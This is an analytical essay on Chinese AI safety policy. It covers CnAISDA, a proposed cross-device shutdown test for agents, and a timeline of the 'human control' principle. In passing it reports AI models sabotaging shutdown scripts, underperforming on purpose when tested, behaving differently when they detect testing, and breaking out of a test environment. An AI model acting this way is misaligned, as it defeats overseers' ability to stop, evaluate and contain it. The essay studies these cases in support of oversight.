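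In September 2026 the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, called for the swift creation of a comprehensive system to prevent and control AI risks, according to China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026). A powerful minister evidently takes these risks seriously. But he made this call two years after the Party had made AI safety supervision a goal, so he is very unlikely to have thought the association had provided such a system.

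On balance, the sceptics are right about the association, though not about all of its leaders, some of whom merit the optimists' view. The association has achieved less than its founders hoped even in diplomacy, since China was still missing from the network's meeting five months after the launch. There would be good reason to revise this judgement if the association received a budget, addressed a report in Chinese to a ministry, or gained an official mandate to test models.

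### Where CnAISDA stands on the two ladders

Invited talks are the closest access the association is known to offer foreign researchers. Anyone could watch the 2025 forum, and foreigners attended the 2026 dialogue by invitation. The association has no known consultations, joint papers with foreigners or visiting posts of its own.

The association's influence comes mostly through commentary. It may also advise ministries, as Singer and colleagues report, but no one has traced a rule, standard or official test to advice from the association as a body. Its members have their own influence, in some cases much more than the association has, and they would keep it if the association closed.

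## Wording a proposal and checking whether it reached policy

A proposal is most likely to succeed with Chinese officials if it describes a fault they already recognize, such as an agent that ignores a stop command, and includes a way to test for it. General warnings that AI may escape human control are now familiar in Beijing, but they rarely include anything an official can act on. Checking whether an idea reached policy requires comparing dated texts, because Chinese officials may use a foreign researcher's words without having read the research.

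### Which arguments work with Chinese officials

Alvin Graylin and Paul Triolo drew different conclusions from the 2026 World AI Conference. Graylin, whose contacts understood safety mainly as control of information, doubted that proposals about loss of control over AI would win support. He thought joint work against people who misuse AI for cyber, biological or chemical attacks had better prospects. Triolo called Xi Jinping's remarks on safety "groundbreaking" and thought foreigners should now take China's safety community seriously.

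Graylin's advice is partly a prediction. He also found little Chinese attention to biological and chemical misuse, so officials were not asking for help with it. He had firmer evidence for another approach, because several of his contacts volunteered support for an international safety evaluation standard modelled on the work of the International Atomic Energy Agency.

Xi's speech gives each of them some support. Safety is the second of its four main points, after openness and innovation. Xi (2026), in *Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping at opening ceremony*, called for laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response to "ensure that AI is always under human control". Near the end he asked for better measures to "forestall loss of control". He mentioned "abuses and malicious use" but not cyberattacks or biological or chemical weapons, so Graylin's preferred subjects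 have no more support in the speech than loss of control does. He also didn't mention censorship, though he said that humanity's common values must shape AI's values.

Rebecca Arcesati of MERICS wrote in DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference* that she knew of no earlier time Xi had spoken specifically about losing control of AI. In January, he had raised the danger at a Politburo study session about future technologies in general. But she warned that "control" in Chinese policy can also mean political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology.

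Other senior figures had already said similar things. In 2023 China's UN ambassador, Zhang Jun, told the Security Council that people must be able to "press the stop button at critical moments", as MIRI records. In January 2025 Vice-Premier Ding Xuexiang compared reckless competition in AI to a "gray rhino", an obvious danger that people ignore. The remark described as "groundbreaking" was therefore new mainly because of who made it.

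On AI agents, Triolo's reading has held up better. Zhao Zhiguo, a former chief engineer of MIIT, said shortly before Xi's speech that the risk from agents had grown from technical failure to "decisions out of control" (决策失控), according to 经济日报's *筑牢智能体发展安全防线* (2026). In September, TC260 named "agents' behaviour getting out of control" (智能体行为失控) as a prominent risk in its AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0. One measure against loss of control, under the plainer name of emergency shutdown, had been in the planned mandatory standard for agents since April, three months before Graylin's visit.

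Graylin's warning still applies to proposals about superintelligence. No known Chinese rule or standard deals with a system more capable than people, and a drafter who receives such a proposal has no project to add it to.

### One proposal in two forms

The researcher in Munich could present the shutdown test in a form that would probably fail:

> Advanced AI could escape human control and cause human extinction. China should halt work on any model that resists shutdown and let international inspectors verify the halt.

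TC260's drafters can't order a halt, and the proposal contains nothing they could measure. It would also be hard to persuade officials to accept foreign inspectors when they have just heard Xi object to countries that place their own security above that of others.

The same researcher could send the drafters this:

> An agent may keep working on a second device after its user stops it. Framework 3.0 lists refusal to stop as a risk, and the planned agent standard covers emergency shutdown. We propose the clause "After a stop command, every process the agent has started, on any device, shall end within one minute." To check compliance, a tester starts a task on two devices, gives the command, and counts the processes still running a minute later. Code and results for three Chinese open models are attached.

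The one-minute limit is an illustration, and laboratory trials would have to determine a reasonable limit. An official can use the second version because it fits an existing project, contains a sentence that could go into the text, and comes with a test a laboratory can repeat.

It also helps to use terms that Chinese officials have already approved. The Chinese text of Framework 3.0 has equivalents for many of the terms foreign safety researchers use.

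| Term in foreign research | Term in Framework 3.0 | Literal meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Misalignment | 行为偏离预期 | Behaviour that departs from expectations |
| Sandbagging | 隐藏真实能力 | Hiding real abilities |
| Ability to shut a system down | 可中断性 | Interruptibility |
| Recursive self-improvement | 自我递归提升 | Recursive self-improvement |
| Existential or extreme risk | 灾难性风险 | Catastrophic risk |
| Red line | 安全底线 | Safety bottom line |

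The terms are not exact equivalents. A "catastrophic risk" need not threaten human survival, and a "bottom line" can be any minimum requirement, so the researcher should define the term once in the proposal.

The reworded proposal drops the halt and the inspectors, which may be the parts the researcher cares about most. It covers only agents offered to the public, because the standard does, and leaves out those AI companies use internally. It also tests the stop mechanism but not the model's tendency to resist being stopped. A model that detects that it is being tested could stop on command in the laboratory and behave differently elsewhere. Officials who see a working stop button may also decide the problem is solved.

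The researcher can limit the last danger by adding one sentence on what the test does not measure and citing a published paper that makes the wider argument. Hiding that argument would be a mistake, because Chinese drafters can look up a foreigner's publications. Someone who has signed a public statement about extinction will look evasive if the proposal presents shutdown purely as a matter of product quality.

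Graylin's misuse framing suits a test of whether a model helps people make pathogens, because the test measures misuse. The framing would distort a proposal about shutting down AI agents, because an agent can fail to stop even when nobody involved has bad intentions.

Scholars have more room than drafters to discuss extreme cases. *从二阶防控到四阶规避* (翁春露, 2025) used the image of an AI "Chernobyl accident" and argued from "bottom-line thinking" (底线思维), the Party's term for preparing for the worst outcome. It recommends safety thresholds, worst-case planning and backup systems. 翁春露 was a doctoral student at the Central Party School, so the article is evidence of what one can publish there, not of what leaders believe. A researcher who wants to keep the catastrophic argument could argue the same way in a joint article with a Chinese scholar and send the narrow clause to TC260 separately.

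### How to trace an idea

Sheehan works backwards from a finished regulation, but a researcher who wants to know what became of one idea has to start with the idea and trace it forward.

To check whether a proposal reached policy, a researcher first looks for the earliest statement, in any language, of the narrowest version of the idea. "Count the processes still running on every device" is specific enough that a match suggests a connection, while "People should be able to stop AI" is too common to trace. The earliest statement may well be someone else's, in which case the researcher can at most claim to have passed the idea on.

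Next, the researcher searches Chinese documents for the idea and takes each date from the original, because summaries can be wrong. MIRI, for example, dates the founding of CnAISDA to June 2025, four months after its launch in Paris. Newspapers can also overstate a document's status. China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026) attributed Framework 3.0 to "the Chinese government", although TC260 issued it and it is not binding. Geopolitechs links to the CAC pages with the Chinese and English texts of the framework's first two versions. Saving copies is wise because Chinese institutions sometimes take documents down.

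Citations are better evidence of influence than general acknowledgements. In the preface to *人工智能风险治理报告* (2024), CAICT wrote that it had drawn widely on international action and the efforts of other economies, which could refer to almost anyone's work abroad. CAICT's January 2026 report cites particular experiments, each of which can be traced to one team.

When a policy document doesn't cite a proposal, shared names and meetings can still show a possible route between them. *超级智能时代的风险转变与伦理应对* (杨庆峰 et al., 2026), a Fudan University report on superintelligence, lists Angelo Cangelosi of the University of Manchester and Fan Kefeng of CESI among its advisers. CESI is one of the three lead drafters of the agent standard, so ideas could have passed from a British university to a Chinese standards body through these advisers. But the two may never have met, and Fan may not work on that standard.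 The next step would be to ask one of them.

The last step is to test rival explanations. Chinese experts may have had the idea first, both sides may have taken it from a third source, an incident may have made it obvious, or a leader's speech may have made it obligatory. The best evidence of influence is a detail that none of these would produce, such as an unusual threshold or even a mistake copied from the researcher's paper.

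### The idea that people must keep control of AI, 2021 to 2026

This idea is a good test of the method because foreign researchers have campaigned for it and Chinese officials have adopted it. One of the later Chinese texts is version 2.0 of the AI Safety Governance Framework, which *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) compares with version 1.0.

| Date | Text or speaker | Wording |
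|---|---|---|
| September 2021 | Ethical norms from MOST's expert committee | "ensure that AI is always under human control" (确保人工智能始终处于人类控制之下) |
| March 2023 | Foreign open letter calling for a pause | "Should we risk loss of control of our civilization?" |
| May 2023 | Center for AI Safety's open statement | "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" |
| July 2023 | Zhang Jun at the UN Security Council | "ensure that risks beyond human control do not occur" |
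| October 2023 | China's Global AI Governance Initiative | "ensure that AI always remains under human control" |
| November 2023 | Bletchley Declaration, signed by China | "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent" |
| September 2024 | Framework 1.0 | "attempting to seize control from humans" |
| September 2025 | Framework 2.0 | "humans retain the final decision-making authority" |
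| April 2026 | WG9's agent standard, in SESEC's summary | Human intervention and emergency shutdown |
| July 2026 | Xi at the World AI Conference | "forestall loss of control" |
| September 2026 | Framework 3.0 | "agents' behaviour getting out of control" (智能体行为失控) |

**The 2021 norms.** The 16-character Chinese clause in the first row appears verbatim in the 2023 initiative, Framework 3.0 and Xi's speech, which Xinhua published in Chinese as *习近平在2026世界人工智能大会暨人工智能全球治理高级别会议开幕式上的主旨讲话* (2026). Xi's best-known sentence on AI safety ends with words that MOST's committee, chaired by Xue Lan, had published almost five years earlier. The norms came before the 2023 letters, the first safety summit and the International Dialogues on AI Safety, so none of these can be the source of the wording.

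The clause meant something slightly different in 2021. The words before it give people the right to refuse an AI service, to leave an interaction with AI and to suspend a system at any time. These are mostly users' rights, and they don't presuppose an AI that resists. In the 2023 initiative, the clause is among the duties of developers. In Xi's speech, it follows a call to prevent malicious use. Someone who searched only for the phrase would miss these changes.

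Zeng Yi signed both 2023 open letters and belongs to the committee that wrote the norms. This clearly links the Chinese and foreign texts, but he signed the letters after his committee had published a similar principle. In July 2023, he also warned the Security Council of human extinction. Zhang Jun's remarks at that meeting were milder, and the foreign ministry had presumably prepared them.

China published the Global AI Governance Initiative two weeks before the Bletchley summit. The summit may have affected the timing, since China had a reason to publish its own position first, but the clause about human control was already two years old.

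**Frameworks 1.0 and 2.0.** Foreign influence is more plausible here. The 2021 norms did not mention AI acting against people, but TC260's Framework 1.0 warned of AI that acquires resources on its own, copies itself, becomes self-aware and seeks power. Six months earlier, Chinese and foreign scientists at the Beijing dialogue had called for red lines against two of these dangers, self-copying and power-seeking, and then met senior officials.

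But the red lines do not mention self-awareness, so the drafters used at least one other source or added it themselves. OpenAI had also discussed power-seeking and self-replication in its public GPT-4 report in March 2023. The dialogue may have made these ideas more respectable in Beijing, but no public evidence shows that the drafters took them from it.

Framework 1.0 offered little against this danger beyond "emergency management and control measures" for AI in key sectors. Version 2.0 was more specific, proposing "circuit breakers and one-click control" for extreme situations. Sheehan and Singer report that the legal scholar Hong Yanqing considered the new version's treatment of extreme risks one of the most important updates.

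The emergency shutdown provision in WG9's standard has plausible domestic origins. The 2021 norms gave people the right to suspend a system, Zhang wanted a stop button, and Framework 2.0 proposed one-click control. Emergency stops are also standard on factory machines. CAICT cited Palisade Research's shutdown experiment three months before WG9 discussed the standard, so foreign evidence may have strengthened the case, but the drafters could have reached the same provision without it.

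**Xi's speech and Framework 3.0.** Xi spoke of "inherent and secondary risks". TC260 was already using both categories. It had added secondary risks in Framework 2.0, as the legal scholar Wen Yuheng explained on CCTV's *新闻1+1*. Xi's speechwriters may have taken the terms from TC260, or both may have drawn on internal documents.

The influence then ran the other way, from Xi's speech to Framework 3.0. Section 1.5 repeats 50 consecutive characters of Xi's Chinese text, not counting punctuation, and the preface copies much of a sentence about the pace of innovation. Xi's speech is a far better explanation for the September text's wording on early warning and emergency response than a proposal made by a foreign researcher in the spring, though that researcher might mistake the wording for their own success.

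Apart from Xi's sentences, the drafters chose the framework's content themselves. The preface warns that AI is beginning to improve itself and may develop in ways people can't foresee or control. The framework also calls for study of shared norms on catastrophic risks. A box describes models that altered or disabled a shutdown script, deliberately performed worse when they noticed they were being tested, or broke out of a test environment into real systems.

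### What foreign researchers can claim

The principle of human control was already in China's 2021 norms, so foreign researchers can't credit it to their recent contacts with China. Older foreign texts might have influenced those norms. The Asilomar principles of 2017 included one on human control, and the EU's 2019 ethics guidelines listed human agency and oversight as their first requirement. But these resemblances are broad, and Xi had asked for "controllable" AI in 2018, so the 2021 wording is most likely Chinese in origin.

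Foreign researchers have a much better claim to the evidence in Framework 3.0's special box. The box mentions an altered shutdown script, a distinctive detail from Palisade's experiment, in which OpenAI's o3 sometimes sabotaged the script meant to turn it off. TC260 attributes the cases only to "industry reports", so the drafters may have read Palisade's work, CAICT's summary or a news story, but the finding came from abroad whichever they read.

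Framework 3.0's wording about escape from a test environment probably comes from an incident rather than a study. It matches the OpenAI model's attack on Hugging Face in July 2026. A UN scientific panel reviewed the attack on 21 September, according to 青州广电's *面对AI“越界” 各国如何携手守住边界？* (2026), but the panel's brief can't explain the wording because TC260 had published the framework a week earlier.

| Part of the Chinese texts | Fair claim for foreign researchers |
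|---|---|
| The principle that AI must stay under human control | None from recent contact |
| Self-copying and power-seeking in Framework 1.0 | Plausible influence through the Beijing dialogue or published work |
| Emergency shutdown in the agent standard | Possible supporting evidence |
| Shutdown sabotage in Framework 3.0 | Strong claim to the finding, none to the policy |

Publishing a finding was enough for the strongest claim in the table. Meetings may still matter for detailed clauses, which drafters are less likely to pick up from the news.

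The Munich researcher can check whether the proposal had any influence once TC260 publishes its draft agent standard. If the draft requires testers to check a second device, the researcher can compare its date and wording with the versions sent to the drafters. If it only requires a stop button, the researcher has no particular claim to have influenced it, since that provision already existed in April 2026. A short log of what the researcher sent, to whom and when makes this comparison possible.

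It is best to ask Chinese contacts before claiming credit in public. A drafter may be happy to use a foreign test but object if a funder announces in its newsletter that a foreigner shaped a Chinese standard.

### Signs that an idea has not got through

Repeated invitations to speak show that the hosts find a researcher useful, but perhaps only as proof that their event is international. Never being shown a draft doesn't prove that the proposal has been ignored, because drafters may not be free to share unpublished text. Technical questions are a better sign of interest in the proposal. If after two events nobody has asked for the code, disputed a threshold or named the engineer responsible, the researcher should take the idea to another body.

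Framework 1.0 is the clearest example of a phrase entering policy without a requirement, because its most alarming sentence had no matching safeguard. A more recent case to watch is the voluntary pact on agents that CAICT, Huawei, Tencent and 17 other organizations launched at the Wuzhen summit in November 2026, as 科技日报 reported. It covers trust between agents and the infrastructure that connects them, but because it is voluntary, it doesn't require anyone to pass a test.

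Whether a proposal becomes a requirement or only a recommendation often depends on one Chinese character. National standards use 应 ("shall") for requirements and 宜 ("should") for recommendations, so companies are free to ignore a shutdown clause written with 宜. The researcher should also check whether the standard includes a test method, since companies can interpret a requirement as they like if there is no test for it.

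Even a mandatory clause may change little if nobody checks products against it. In CCTV's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (September 2026), Wang Zhiwei, a division head at the CAC's data and technology centre, said that China still lacked routine professional testing of models' safety guardrails, and routine testing for contaminated training data and backdoors in open-source components. In the same piece, Li Yangchun of the China Academy of Cyberspace Studies described a system that combines companies' own assessments, third-party checks and spot checks by regulators. The gaps Wang listed are a reason to doubt that this system is fully working.

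Once the agent standard takes effect, the researcher can look for published test results, penalties and products that companies have had to change. Anyone who can lawfully obtain a few of the agents can run the stop test on them. If an agent keeps working on a second device after the user stops it, the next useful step is to send the results to the developer and then to CNCERT, which helped draft the standard.
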